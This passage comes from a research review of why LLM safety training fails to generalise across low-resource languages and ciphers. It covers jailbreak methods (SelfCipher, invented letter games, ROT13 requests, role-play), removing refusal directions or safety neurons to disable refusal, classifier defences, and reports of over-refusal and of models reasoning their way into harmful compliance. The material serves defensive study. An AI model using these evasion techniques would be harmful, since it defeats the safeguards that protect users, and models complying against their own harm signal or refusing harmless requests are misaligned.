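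Zhang and colleagues propose three causes that may compound one another:

- About a third of o1-mini's replies were "boundary" cases, which stay safe but discuss the dangerous subject at length, such as a careful answer about whether Hitler had any good ideas. A student may learn to engage with such subjects without learning where to stop.
- Distillation may amplify the teacher's own weaknesses.
- Training on a narrow task can erase earlier abilities, including earlier safety training. The lower mathematics scores fit this explanation.

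To test the first cause, the researchers used another model to sort the replies and trained only on the 57% that it classed as simple refusals. Llama 3 and Qwen3 became safer than they were originally. Gemma still became less safe, but by a smaller amount, and all three models still got worse at mathematics.

Besides the boundary replies, this test also removed the 2,734 replies (9.7% of the total) that the sorting model had put in neither category. These included answers that complied with harmful requests and answers that made no sense. Training on compliant answers could weaken safety by itself, so the improvement cannot all be credited to removing boundary cases. A test that removed only the compliant and nonsensical replies would separate the two effects.

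The languages themselves are unlikely to be the cause, because Qin and colleagues' refusal training also used XSafety requests, with different replies, and reduced Llama 3's failures on the same benchmark. The distillation results also complicate Deng and colleagues' suggestion that longer, more explanatory refusals would help. Lemofouet and colleagues say in their review that the distillation improved resistance to jailbreaks in both high- and low-resource languages, but training on all the replies improved none of the three models overall.

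### What safety data exists in Hausa, Swahili and French

Translation would matter less if developers could find enough safety data written in each language. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) examined 20 datasets that cover Hausa, Swahili or French. They checked each dataset's description against the methods in its paper and, where possible, the released files. They assessed each language within a dataset separately, which made 25 entries: seven for Hausa, ten for Swahili and eight for French. The table shows the best kind of data they found for each type of harm.

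| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native |
| Self-harm | None | Culturally adapted translation | Native |
| Extremism | None | Native, partial | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Culturally adapted translation | Native |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated | Native | Translated |

Neither Hausa nor Swahili had any native data on self-harm or sexual content, and Hausa had no self-harm data of any kind. Onuoha and colleagues consider this the most worrying gap, because people often refer to these subjects through idioms and euphemisms that a translation from English would miss. Much of the native data in both languages consists of labelled tweets. These can be used to train a classifier to detect hate speech, but they contain no examples of how a chat model should answer a harmful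 request.

Published dataset sizes can overstate how much data is available. One Hausa benchmark was described as having 986 items, but only 300 had been released, and four Swahili datasets drew on the same pool of tweets. Another project used the same process to translate policy documents into Swahili and Hausa. The Swahili documents scored 93.3 for quality, but the Hausa ones scored 66.4, below the project's threshold of 70. The project's Hausa conversations scored 93.3, so the problem was specific to the policy documents.

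A language's overall resources do not fully explain these gaps. Swahili has native misinformation data because researchers built a dataset around an election, while French has none. Annotators agreed least on one Swahili dataset (0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement), while agreement on one Hausa dataset was 0.75. One large French collection has no human labels for harm. Onuoha and colleagues conclude that the data also depends on what local researchers have chosen to work on. Their sample covers only three languages, one person rated each entry, and they expect they missed some datasets.

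They also suggest that a lack of native multi-turn data may help explain why harmful conversations still work in African languages. But in Marx and Dunaiski's tests, such conversations worked even more often in English, so missing Hausa or Swahili data cannot be the main explanation.

### Covering thousands of languages

Qin and colleagues put the cost of generating replies with GPT-4o at $650 for refusals and $1,200 for preference pairs. If the larger sum covers their four training languages, the same data for 1,000 languages would cost about $300,000, which a large developer could easily afford. Finding people to check the data would be harder. In the project with the poor Hausa translations, one native speaker reviewed 20 samples per language. The distillation experiment shows that unchecked replies can do harm even when they come from a relatively safe model.

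The results on held-out languages suggest that developers need not train on every language. Training on four languages made Llama 3 safer in six others, so a developer could train on a varied handful and spend more effort testing the rest. This works poorly when the model hardly knows a language, as with Qwen3 in Swahili. Teaching it the language first risks making it less safe. Lemofouet and colleagues cite an experiment by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which fine-tuning on a new language weakened a model's safety even though the training data was harmless.

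Transfer from English is also untested for harms that people express differently in other languages. MultiJail's requests are translations from English, so a model can do well on the Swahili version without recognizing how a Swahili speaker would hint at suicide. A test of that would need requests written by speakers of the language, the kind of data Onuoha and colleagues found missing.

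## Experiments on training against encoded and ciphered requests

A developer who finds that a model answers harmful requests in Base64 can add such requests, paired with refusals, to the model's training data. The model will probably refuse them afterwards, but the refusals alone don't show what it has learned. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) separates decoding a disguised instruction from recognizing its harmful intent, and a model can learn to refuse without doing either. The table lists four things a model might learn from training on one cipher, and how it would then respond to requests in that cipher and in a new one it can read.

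| What the model learned | Trained cipher, harmful | Trained cipher, harmless | New cipher, harmful | New cipher, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything in the trained cipher | Refuses | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| Refuse everything that looks encoded | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Recognize harm in the trained cipher only | Refuses | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| Judge the decoded meaning | Refuses | Answers | Refuses | Answers |

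Harmful requests in the trained cipher get the same result in every row. A test can show that a model responds to the meaning of a request only if it includes both harmful and harmless requests in a cipher that wasn't used in training.

### Refusal training on ordinary requests

Wang and colleagues argue that refusal training fails to elicit what models already know. They trained five open base models on data that contained no disguised requests. The data paired harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers, all written by GPT-4o. A small dataset had 800 harmful and 2,500 harmless requests, and a large one had 5,000 harmful and 30,000 harmless requests.

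They then tested the models on 200 plain harmful requests and on the same requests in SelfCipher, a CipherChat attack whose prompt mentions a cipher but leaves the text in ordinary language. The last two columns show results for a second version of each model, which Wang and colleagues trained to reason about safety before replying.

| Attack success rate (small / large dataset) | Plain requests, refusal training | SelfCipher, refusal training | SelfCipher, reasoning, small | SelfCipher, reasoning, large |
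|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% / 3.5% | 50.0% / 58.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% / 1.5% | 96.5% / 94.5% | 18.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.5% / 8.5% | 56.0% / 87.5% | 20.0% | 3.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 17.5% / 2.5% | 83.0% / 91.5% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 7.5% / 2.0% | 81.0% / 92.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The larger dataset made every model safer on plain requests, but four of the five became more vulnerable to SelfCipher. One possible reason is that the larger dataset had about six times as many harmful requests but 12 times as many harmless ones. The models' ability to follow instructions and examples, which SelfCipher exploits, may have improved faster than their ability to refuse.

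With the large dataset, Llama 3.1 70B was slightly safer than Llama 3.1 8B on plain requests but much less safe against SelfCipher. Krasnodębska and colleagues saw a similar reversal between English and low-resource languages in models of the same two sizes. Wang and colleagues updated all of the 8B model's parameters but only a small set of added parameters in the 70B model, so size was not the only difference between them.

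When an attack counted as a success only if no sampled reply was safe, sampling more replies lowered SelfCipher's success rate. Against the 8B model, it fell from 58.0% with one reply to 34.0% with eight and 16.5% with 64. Against the 70B model, it fell from 94.5% with one reply to 71.0% with eight and 35.0% with 128.

The 70B figures suggest that the model's knowledge was hard to elicit. If every request had the same chance of an unsafe reply, a rate of 71% after eight replies would imply a chance of about 96% per reply, and less than 1% of requests would still succeed after 128 replies. The actual figure was 35%, meaning that the model gave no safe reply in 128 attempts for about a third of the requests.

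### Training a model to reason from safety guidelines

To teach reasoning, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o each harmful request with written instructions to work through the request in steps, reflect on its progress, score the safety of its reasoning from 0 to 1, and base its final answer on the score. They used other models to filter out replies that did not follow the instructions or failed to refuse.

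The researchers then removed the guidelines and trained the smaller model to assign a higher probability, p(T, y | x), to the reasoning T and final reply y given only the request x. The model therefore has to produce the reasoning without being given the guidelines. Its developer can hide the reasoning from users.

With the large dataset, this training nearly eliminated successful SelfCipher attacks. The harmful requests were the same as in refusal training and GPT-4o again wrote the replies, so the gain must come from the added reasoning or the filtering of replies. The method worked less well against persuasion attacks, which still succeeded 44% of the time against the 8B model and 38% against the 70B model.

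A further experiment on an 8B Llama model added the guidelines one at a time:

| Attack success rate, small dataset | SelfCipher | Role-play jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 50.0% | 31.5% |
| Reasoning in steps | 2.5% | 30.0% |
| Reasoning and reflection | 2.0% | 11.0% |
| Reasoning, reflection and a final check | 0.5% | 4.5% |

Step-by-step reasoning alone almost stopped SelfCipher but did little against role play. In one example, the model noted in its reasoning that a request was harmful but still fulfilled it, because the role-play prompt had asked for two answers in different voices. A model can therefore recognize that a request is harmful without refusing it, so training has to teach the model to refuse when it recognizes harm.

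Despite its name, SelfCipher gives the model nothing to decode. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning can carry safety over to an unfamiliar kind of prompt, but not to Base64 or an invented cipher. Wang and colleagues checked that the models could still write code, solve mathematics problems and use software tools, but these checks do not show whether the models would also refuse a harmless question in the SelfCipher format.

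A model can resist SelfCipher without this training. SelfCipher had an attack success rate of 0% on Meta's chat version of Llama 3 8B before Wang and colleagues modified the model. Meta may have trained against SelfCipher, which had been public for months when the model was released, or its broader safety training may have been enough.

### Fine-tuning on invented language games

Long, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on disguised requests. They invented eight language games, each of which alters the spelling of English words by a simple rule, and trained the model on one game at a time. Each training set had 300 harmful requests in the game, paired with refusals, and 810 ordinary questions and answers in the same game, to discourage the model from refusing everything.

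They then attacked each fine-tuned version in all eight games. The attack prompt also forbade the model to refuse, so it exploited competing objectives as well as an unfamiliar form. The last column below shows the average result for the seven versions trained on other games.

| Game | Before fine-tuning | Trained on this game | Trained on another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A string inserted between letters | 91% | 2% | 46% |
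| 2. A digit before odd-numbered letters | 66% | 2% | 32% |
| 3. A digit before even-numbered letters | 80% | 4% | 35% |
| 4. Inner letters reversed | 84% | 3% | 26% |
| 5. Last letter moved to the front | 74% | 6% | 47% |
| 6. First letter moved to the end | 51% | 8% | 50% |
| 7. Vowels replaced | 55% | 2% | 69% |
| 8. Letters replaced by similar symbols | 25% | 1% | 72% |

Refusal training worked very well on the game it covered. Long and colleagues conclude that the protection did not reliably spread to other games, where attacks succeeded up to 75% of the time. The results look more mixed when compared with the rates before fine-tuning, since the average attack success rate fell by at least a third in five games, barely changed in one and rose in two.

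The comparison with the original model may not be sound, though. The paper says that people judged its final results, and its figures for the original model cover a full benchmark. But all 56 results for untrained games are identical to those in Peng's 2024 preprint, which used 300 questions and had GPT-4o mini label the replies. Some of the apparent rises and falls may therefore come from the change of questions or judge. For example, unsafe answers in game 8 appear to nearly triple after the model is trained to refuse in any of seven other games, and it is hard to believe that the training caused this.

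The choice of training game also made little difference to attack success on the other games. For example, attacks in game 1 succeeded 42% to 51% of the time whichever other game the model had trained on. If protection spread through similarity, the two digit games should have protected each other much more than unrelated games did, but attack success rates were only seven to eight percentage points lower than after training on the other games. Any general fall in attack success may reflect slightly more caution from fine-tuning rather than an ability to spot harm in related forms.

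In the clearest test, Long and colleagues gave the model trained on game 1 requests that followed the same rule but used four other inserted strings. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time with the original string and 98%, 94%, 90% and 75% of the time with the new ones. The model must have understood most of the requests with new strings, because it gave harmful answers to them. It had learned to refuse harmful requests containing the original string, but this refusal did not extend to the same game with a different string.

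Training on more games did not solve the problem. After the model was trained on games 2 to 8 together, attacks succeeded 2% to 7% of the time in those games but 76% of the time in game 1. That is lower than the original 91%, though higher than after training on any single other game. This odd result comes from one model and one held-out game, so it doesn't show that variety is harmful, but seven games were not enough to teach the model a general rule.

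Safety training generalized further between natural languages in Qin and colleagues' experiment than it did with the invented games in Long and colleagues'. One possible reason is that models get a lot of practice connecting the meanings of different languages during pretraining, but none with a game invented for the test. The training methods also differed. Long and colleagues used only 300 harmful requests per game and paired them with direct refusals, so they did not test whether a model that learned to decode a request and reason about it before answering would do better.

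### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI took that approach with o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before replying. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for teaching a model the text of OpenAI's safety policies and how to apply them. Training starts from a reasoning model that has learned to be helpful but has seen no safety data.

The supervised stage resembles the method of Wang and colleagues. A model is given a request and the relevant policy, and writes reasoning that refers to the policy. A reward model, also given the policy, filters the results. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the reasoning model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the policy without being given it.

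In the reinforcement learning stage, the model is trained on further prompts, and a reward model that is given the policy scores its answers. This stage is meant to teach the model to use its reasoning more effectively. Neither stage needs people to write example answers, so it is cheaper to cover more kinds of request.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks o1 in ROT13 for an untraceable way to take payments for an adult website. The user also tells o1 to answer in plain text without printing the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the request into English and notes that the user wants to avoid the police. It then checks the policy on helping with wrongdoing and refuses.

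Here the model applied a rule about meaning to text it had decoded. Training on stock refusals would not necessarily produce this behavior. But the reasoning also includes a remark that the user is trying to trick the model, so the disguise may have contributed to the refusal. Testing a harmless question in ROT13 with the same instructions would show how much the disguise mattered. A single transcript chosen by the developer also doesn't show how often o1 succeeds.

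OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro across standard tests while refusing fewer harmless requests, so greater caution alone does not explain the result. These comparisons between finished models cannot isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, since the models differed in many other ways.

An ablation, in which researchers leave out part of the training to see what changes, comes closer to answering the question. OpenAI's researchers withheld encoded and non-English data from safety training, then tested the model on both. OpenAI says in its announcement that deliberative alignment generalizes strongly to out-of-distribution safety scenarios, but it gives no figures for encodings. The size of the effect is therefore unclear, as is any gap between a model that had seen encoded examples and one that had not.

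A small project offers a rough parallel for languages. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* compares ways of fine-tuning a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on safety examples. These are its average safety rates in five languages:

| Safety training | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 57.0% |
| English | 66.0% | 75.4% |
| Translated requests | 80.5% | 83.2% |
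| Translated requests and reasoning | 82.6% | 84.2% |

Training in English produced about two thirds of the improvement from the best multilingual training. Most of the rest came from translating the requests, and translating the reasoning added little. Reasoning about safety in English thus carried over to other languages, though not completely. A model this small may behave very differently from o1, and handling encoded requests takes different abilities from handling requests in another language.

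### Later tests of reasoning models

In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi points out that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were designed for use on models without deliberative alignment. Attackers would probably look for weaknesses in the reasoning itself.

*Three Minds, One Legend* tested o4-mini with stacked ciphers. The model still gave unsafe answers in a cipher that it could decode almost perfectly. If OpenAI trained o4-mini by deliberative alignment, as it did earlier o-series models, the method did not teach the model to apply the safety policies to everything it could decode.

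Newer results are more favourable. GPT-5's answers in CipherBench are close to what we would expect from a model that judges the decoded meaning of a request, though OpenAI could have included the test's ciphers in training. The invented ciphers in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks* failed against models that reasoned, which suggests that reasoning can protect a model even against ciphers that were not in its safety training.

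Reasoning alone does not make a model safer, however. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that models trained to reason about mathematics or code began to reason their way into helping with harmful requests, some by imagining good outcomes or legal exceptions. The models could still recognize that the requests were harmful, so the training had made them less likely to refuse requests they recognized as harmful. Adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning raised one seven-billion-parameter model's refusal rate above 95% on safety benchmarks.

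*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) also reports that safety declined as models reasoned for longer. Its measure of alignment failure rose from 7.3% without reasoning to 16.6% with long reasoning for Qwen3 8B, and from 3.1% to 5.4% for Qwen3 14B. Neither study tests encodings, but both suggest that translating a request and thinking about it is not enough unless the model has also learned to act on what it finds. Even deliberative alignment may not remove unsafe behaviour learned earlier. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained this way to their base models.

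### Filters trained on transformed examples

A developer can also train a separate filter on disguised requests and leave the model unchanged. Anthropic's filters are the best-documented example. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filter should permit and block. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining school chemistry and blocks advice on getting restricted chemicals.

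A model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category. Sharma and colleagues then used translation, paraphrase, different system prompts, known jailbreak techniques and combinations of these to change the form of the text but keep its meaning. Another model generated further attacks from descriptions of known techniques. This augmentation directly addresses mismatched generalization by training the filter on the same content in many forms. They found that adding more kinds of transformation generally made the filter more robust.

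The system has one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier estimates after every token whether the full reply will be harmful, so that it can stop a reply partway through. For a reply of T tokens with the correct label y, its training loss is

λ × (next-token prediction loss) − Σₜ log p(y | first t tokens),

where the sum runs over t from 1 to T and λ sets the weight of ordinary language modelling. The classifier does best if it recognizes harmful content as early as possible.

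An output classifier can detect little in a reply written in a cipher that only the input explains. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the input classifier to block any attempt to set up coded communication or to make the output unintelligible without the input. This solves part of the encoding problem without the classifier having to judge the decoded meaning. It also makes harmless coded conversations more likely to be blocked, though a developer may find that acceptable.

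In automated tests with jailbreaks held out from training, Claude refused 14% of attempts without the classifiers and more than 95% with them. These rates combine all kinds of jailbreaks about chemical weapons, so they don't measure how well the classifiers handled encodings in particular, or jailbreaks unlike any in their training data.

The classifiers increased refusals in ordinary use of Claude by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260. Some of these requests may have been harmful, so the increase in wrongful refusals was at most that large. Running the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%.

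Sharma and colleagues had also offered people up to $15,000 to break an earlier prototype. The 405 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten dangerous questions. None found a jailbreak that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, although some extracted harmful information. The prototype refused harmless requests much more often than the later version did, so its robustness and the later version's low refusal rate belong to different systems.

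Anthropic's prototype, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did far better than Huang and colleagues' guard, which used the same model with only a prompt and stopped few cipher attacks. The two tests used different attacks and questions, but they suggest that a guard needs training for the task as well as the ability to read a cipher.

Instead of judging outputs separately, the successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), uses an "exchange classifier" that evaluates each reply together with the conversation before it. A reply that looks harmless alone may be clearly harmful when read with the code that explains it. To save computation, a lighter check runs first and passes only suspicious exchanges to the heavier classifier. Some checks use the model's activations directly. The paper reports fewer wrongful refusals than earlier work.

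Exchange classifiers still have to be able to decode the text. Anthropic's classifier was trained on many transformations, but in Zhu and colleagues' tests, some complex ciphers that Claude could read often got past it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* suggests training the underlying models to resist obfuscation better, so that they can refuse requests the classifier misreads.

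## Evidence from inside the model

A model that answers a harmful request in Zulu may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. The reply alone doesn't show which happened, so researchers examine the model's activations. Some compare the activations that harmful and harmless requests produce. Others change the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes, which is stronger evidence that those activations cause the behaviour.

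### Refusal directions and probes

Researchers treat a token's activations at one layer, typically several thousand numbers, as a point in space. To find a refusal direction, they record the activation h at one layer and one token, usually near the end of the prompt, for many requests of both kinds. They then subtract one average from the other:

r = mean of h over harmful requests − mean of h over harmless requests.

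Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in the activations of chat models controls refusal (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*). Removing this direction at every layer and token effectively disabled refusal, while adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose harmful English requests average (4, 5) and harmless ones (1, 1). Then r = (3, 4), which has length 5, and the projection of any point (a, b) onto it is 0.6a + 0.8b. Suppose the model refuses whenever this projection exceeds 4.

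| Request | Activation | Projection | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, harmless | (1, 1) | 1.4 | Answers |
| English, harmful | (4, 5) | 6.4 | Refuses |
| Second language, harmless | (2, 1) | 2.0 | Answers |
| Second language, harmful | (6, 0) | 3.6 | Answers |

In the second language, harmful and harmless requests are far apart, but mostly along the first coordinate, so the harmful request falls below the threshold. Removing r from the harmful English request reduces its projection to zero, and the model answers it. Adding r to the harmless English request moves it to (4, 5), and the model refuses. In a real model the threshold is less sharp, and the projection predicts refusal only approximately.

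Subtracting averages also mixes harmfulness with refusal, because the model usually refuses the harmful requests. *HARC* (2026) follows earlier work in measuring a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions diverge most in late layers. The paper hypothesizes that some jailbreaks exploit this divergence by suppressing refusal, whether or not the harm signal remains.

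A linear probe is a simple classifier fitted to a model's activations without changing the model. It estimates the probability that a request is harmful as σ(w·h + b), where w and b are the fitted numbers and σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probing as originally a way to find what information a linear readout can decode from a frozen model. A successful probe does not show that the model uses that information. In the example, a probe could use the first coordinate to separate harmful from harmless requests in the second language perfectly, yet the model answers both.

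A probe can also pick up something other than harm, such as the length of a request. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that their harmful requests averaged 86 characters and their harmless ones 74. Length alone partly separated the two, with an AUC of 0.65 (guessing gives 0.5), meaning that a random harmful request was longer than a random harmless one about 65% of the time.

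### A refusal direction that works across languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated English requests into 13 other languages and tested models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. They took the refusal direction from English requests and removed it while the models responded to 572 harmful requests per language. Compliance rose substantially in every language. Directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai also worked, bringing compliance close to 90% or higher in the languages where the models normally refuse.

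Yoruba was the exception among the 14 languages because the models rarely refused in it. Gemma 2 9B answered 0.4% of harmful requests in English and 57% in Yoruba. Removing the English refusal direction raised the Yoruba rate to 87%, so the few refusals in Yoruba also depended on that direction. Adding the direction lowered the rate to 28%, compared with 0% in most other languages.

These interventions are good evidence that refusals in many languages rely on the same direction. Because they add the direction by hand, they do not show that a harmful request in each language activates it strongly enough to cause a refusal. Adding the direction also makes a model refuse harmless English requests, so it is not a ready-made remedy.

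How well a model separates harmful from harmless requests does not explain which languages fail, at least as Wang and colleagues measured it. They attribute the remaining jailbreaks to poor separation outside English. They used the silhouette score, which is 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba. By this measure the model separated Yoruba requests better than German ones, yet it answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. The harmless requests came from a general instruction dataset, so the clusters may partly reflect topic or style.

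### Weak refusal signals in four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* measured how far harmful requests in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi move a model's activations along the English refusal direction. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions, then wrote localized versions with the same intent. If r is the English direction and q is the difference between harmful and harmless requests in another language, the share of the English signal that remains is

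(q · r) / (r · r).

In the two-dimensional example, q = (4, −1) and the share is 8/25, or 32%. These are the paper's results for the literal translations, at layer 16 of models with seven or eight billion parameters:

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

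A negative share means harmful requests moved the activations slightly away from refusal. The one large value, for Llama in Swahili, matches the native speakers' impression that Llama refused comparatively well in that language.

The paper also suggests that the models encode the harmful concepts but that this doesn't trigger refusal. Its evidence is a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996, where 1 means that two directions are identical. This figure compares literal translations with localized versions in the same language, not with English. Both directions also start from the same average of harmless requests, which makes them more alike. The similarity therefore doesn't show that the models understood either version. Native speakers found repetition and invented content in many replies, and corrupted script in Amharic. Better evidence is a single example in which Mistral complied with a harmful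 request in coherent Swahili.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. English is the only language they both cover, and Wang and colleagues warn that their finding may not extend to languages with extremely little data. The papers also measured different things, so refusal could depend on one direction in every language even if harmful requests in Hausa or Twi barely move the activations along that direction. Gemma's results in Yoruba are consistent with this.

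*The Illusion* reports no comparison with a better-covered language, so we can't yet tell how unusual a share of 5% is. It states that no suitable control exists for models this small, but German or Thai would work, since Llama 3.1 8B refuses most harmful requests in both. A complementary test would remove the English direction while a model answers in Hausa. *The Illusion* changed no activations and describes its evidence as correlational.

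### Harm that a probe detects and the model does not refuse

*Minionese* tries to determine whether models lack an internal signal of harm or have one that fails to trigger refusal. Ifebi and colleagues paired each of their 385 harmful requests with a harmless one that differed only in the harmful phrase, which removes most differences in topic and length. They then fitted probes on the same three models in all 18 languages.

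The probes had an AUC of at least 0.85 from early layers onwards in all but the lowest-resource languages. They reached this even in languages such as Hindi and Swahili, where the models often failed to refuse. Ifebi and colleagues call this subthreshold activation, meaning that the harm signal is present but too weak along the refusal direction to cause a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell towards 0.5 in late layers, so the signal seemed to disappear.

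Ifebi and colleagues also compared each language's probe direction with the English one. The angle between them was 40° to 65° for high-resource languages and 85° to 90° for the lowest-resource ones. The component of one direction along another is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.64 at 50° and 0.09 at 85°. They conclude that harmful content in low-resource languages reaches the refusal mechanism too weakly to trigger it.

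The angles are weaker evidence than the AUCs. They compare the harm direction in one language with the harm direction in English, not with the refusal direction. Each direction was also fitted on only 770 requests in a space with thousands of dimensions, where many different directions separate the examples equally well. The angle between two fitted directions could therefore be large even if the model represented harm identically in both languages.

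Across languages, a stronger harm signal went with a weaker refusal signal in Aya (r = −0.79) and Llama (r = −0.68), but with a stronger refusal signal in Qwen2.5 (r = 0.53). Ifebi and colleagues found almost no difference between harmful and harmless Swahili requests along the main shared refusal direction in any model, whereas *The Illusion* found its strongest signal for Swahili in Llama. The discrepancy remains unresolved, since the studies used different requests and defined the direction differently, and neither changed the activations to see which measurement predicts refusals.

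### Switching off shared safety neurons

Other researchers look for individual neurons that affect refusal. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched the attention layers, which move information between tokens. For each language, they listed the neurons that mattered much more for jailbreak prompts than for ordinary ones. A language's shared safety neurons are those on both its own list and the English list.

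Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, searched the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, without using English as the reference. For each of six languages (English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali), they listed the 5,000 neurons that responded most distinctively to unsafe prompts. They call the neurons on all six lists the safety kernel. These neurons make up 0.12% of those analysed in Qwen3 8B and 0.15% in Llama 3.1 8B.

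Both groups switched off the neurons and measured the change in attack success rate on MultiJail, in percentage points:

| Neurons switched off | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| *Who Transfers Safety?*: random | +2.7 | +2.8 |
| *Who Transfers Safety?*: each language's own list | +32.6 | +36.0 |
| *Who Transfers Safety?*: shared with English | +11.9 | +5.7 |
| *Safety Kernel*: random | +1.2 | −2.3 |
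| *Safety Kernel*: each language's own list | +60.4 | +49.9 |
| *Safety Kernel*: shared by all six languages | +52.7 | +45.1 |

The random controls make it unlikely that any small amount of damage would have the same effect. The judge also counted the replies as successful attacks, so the models were still producing answers, not only nonsense. However, the random neurons matched the selected ones in number but not in activity, and switching off a very active neuron disturbs a model more. A stricter control would use random neurons that are as active as the selected ones on harmless prompts.

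The two papers differ on how much of the effect is shared. In *Safety Kernel*, the shared neurons accounted for about 90% of the rise from switching off each language's full list. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, the neurons shared with English accounted for between a sixth and just over a third of the rise, although the paper calls the effects of switching off the shared neurons and the full list comparable. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* also reports that safety neurons are language-specific, and finds them mostly in attention layers. Refusal may rely more on shared neurons in the feed-forward layers, or the difference may come from how each paper chose its neurons.

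Xie and colleagues also tried the reverse intervention. They averaged the kernel's activity during safe refusals in English and Chinese, then added it while the models answered harmful requests in other languages. The attack success rate fell from 20.2% to 12.0% for Qwen3 8B, from 36.0% to 30.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 5.2% to 3.2% for Gemma 2 9B. Activity recorded in two languages therefore reduced unsafe answers in others, but most of those answers remained in all three models. The attack success rate covers only harmful requests, so it can't be used to detect extra refusals of harmless ones.

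### Training the identified neurons

If shared neurons carry safety between languages, training them should help. Zhang, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned only the English safety neurons, about 0.5% of each model's parameters, on jailbreak prompts with safe replies. They compared this with training on English data alone and with training randomly chosen neurons. These are the average attack success rates on MultiJail:

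| Fine-tuning | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 19.9% | 31.5% |
| English data only | 23.5% | 21.7% | 11.0% |
| Multilingual data, random neurons | 5.1% | 19.5% | 13.1% |
| Multilingual data, English safety neurons | 1.6% | 8.8% | 2.2% |

Training the shared neurons on English data made Llama considerably safer but Gemma less safe, so English training did not transfer reliably even through shared neurons. With multilingual data, training random neurons brought more than 60% of the full improvement in Gemma and Llama, so most of the gain in those models did not depend on which neurons were trained. In Qwen3, training random neurons brought almost none of the improvement. Llama's attack success rate in Bengali fell from 66–73% to 13–15%, depending on the benchmark, even when the training data excluded Bengali.

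Xie and colleagues similarly restricted fine-tuning to changes in the kernel's output. This cut Llama's attack success rate from 26.5% to 5.3%. Training an equal number of neurons chosen from English alone cut it to 6.8%, and unrestricted training cut it to 4.7%. The restriction mainly protected other abilities. Llama scored 46% on multilingual arithmetic after restricted training, compared with 38% after unrestricted training and 47% before any. In five languages not used to find the kernel, including Javanese and Vietnamese, the average attack success rate fell from 18.7% to 4.8% for Llama and from 14.4% to 9.0% for Qwen3. In Javanese, a low-resource language, the rate fell from 14.9% to 5.1% for Llama and from 15.2% to 11.1% for Qwen3.

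### Encoded and ciphered requests

Few studies have looked inside models for the cause of encoding failures, and their results are less conclusive. Zhang, Xu and colleagues replaced letters with lookalikes from other alphabets in 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests on matching themes. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of both kinds, compared with 92% of the harmful and 10% of the harmless requests in plain text. Llama could decode most of the altered text, so an inability to read it does not explain the increase in refusals. Much of the increase came from the prompt's announcement that the text was encoded. When the same announcement was placed around unaltered text, Llama refused 83% of harmless requests.

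They then fitted a probe to plain requests, and it separated harmful from harmless encoded requests almost perfectly in all four models they tested. But the encoded requests were versions of the ones used for fitting, so the probe could have been recognizing individual requests instead of harm. On encoded versions of requests left out of the fitting, its AUC fell to between 0.62 and 0.81, lower than on plain text, and the researchers withdrew the result. The lower AUC may mean that the encoding weakened the harm signal, but Zhang, Xu and colleagues do not claim this.

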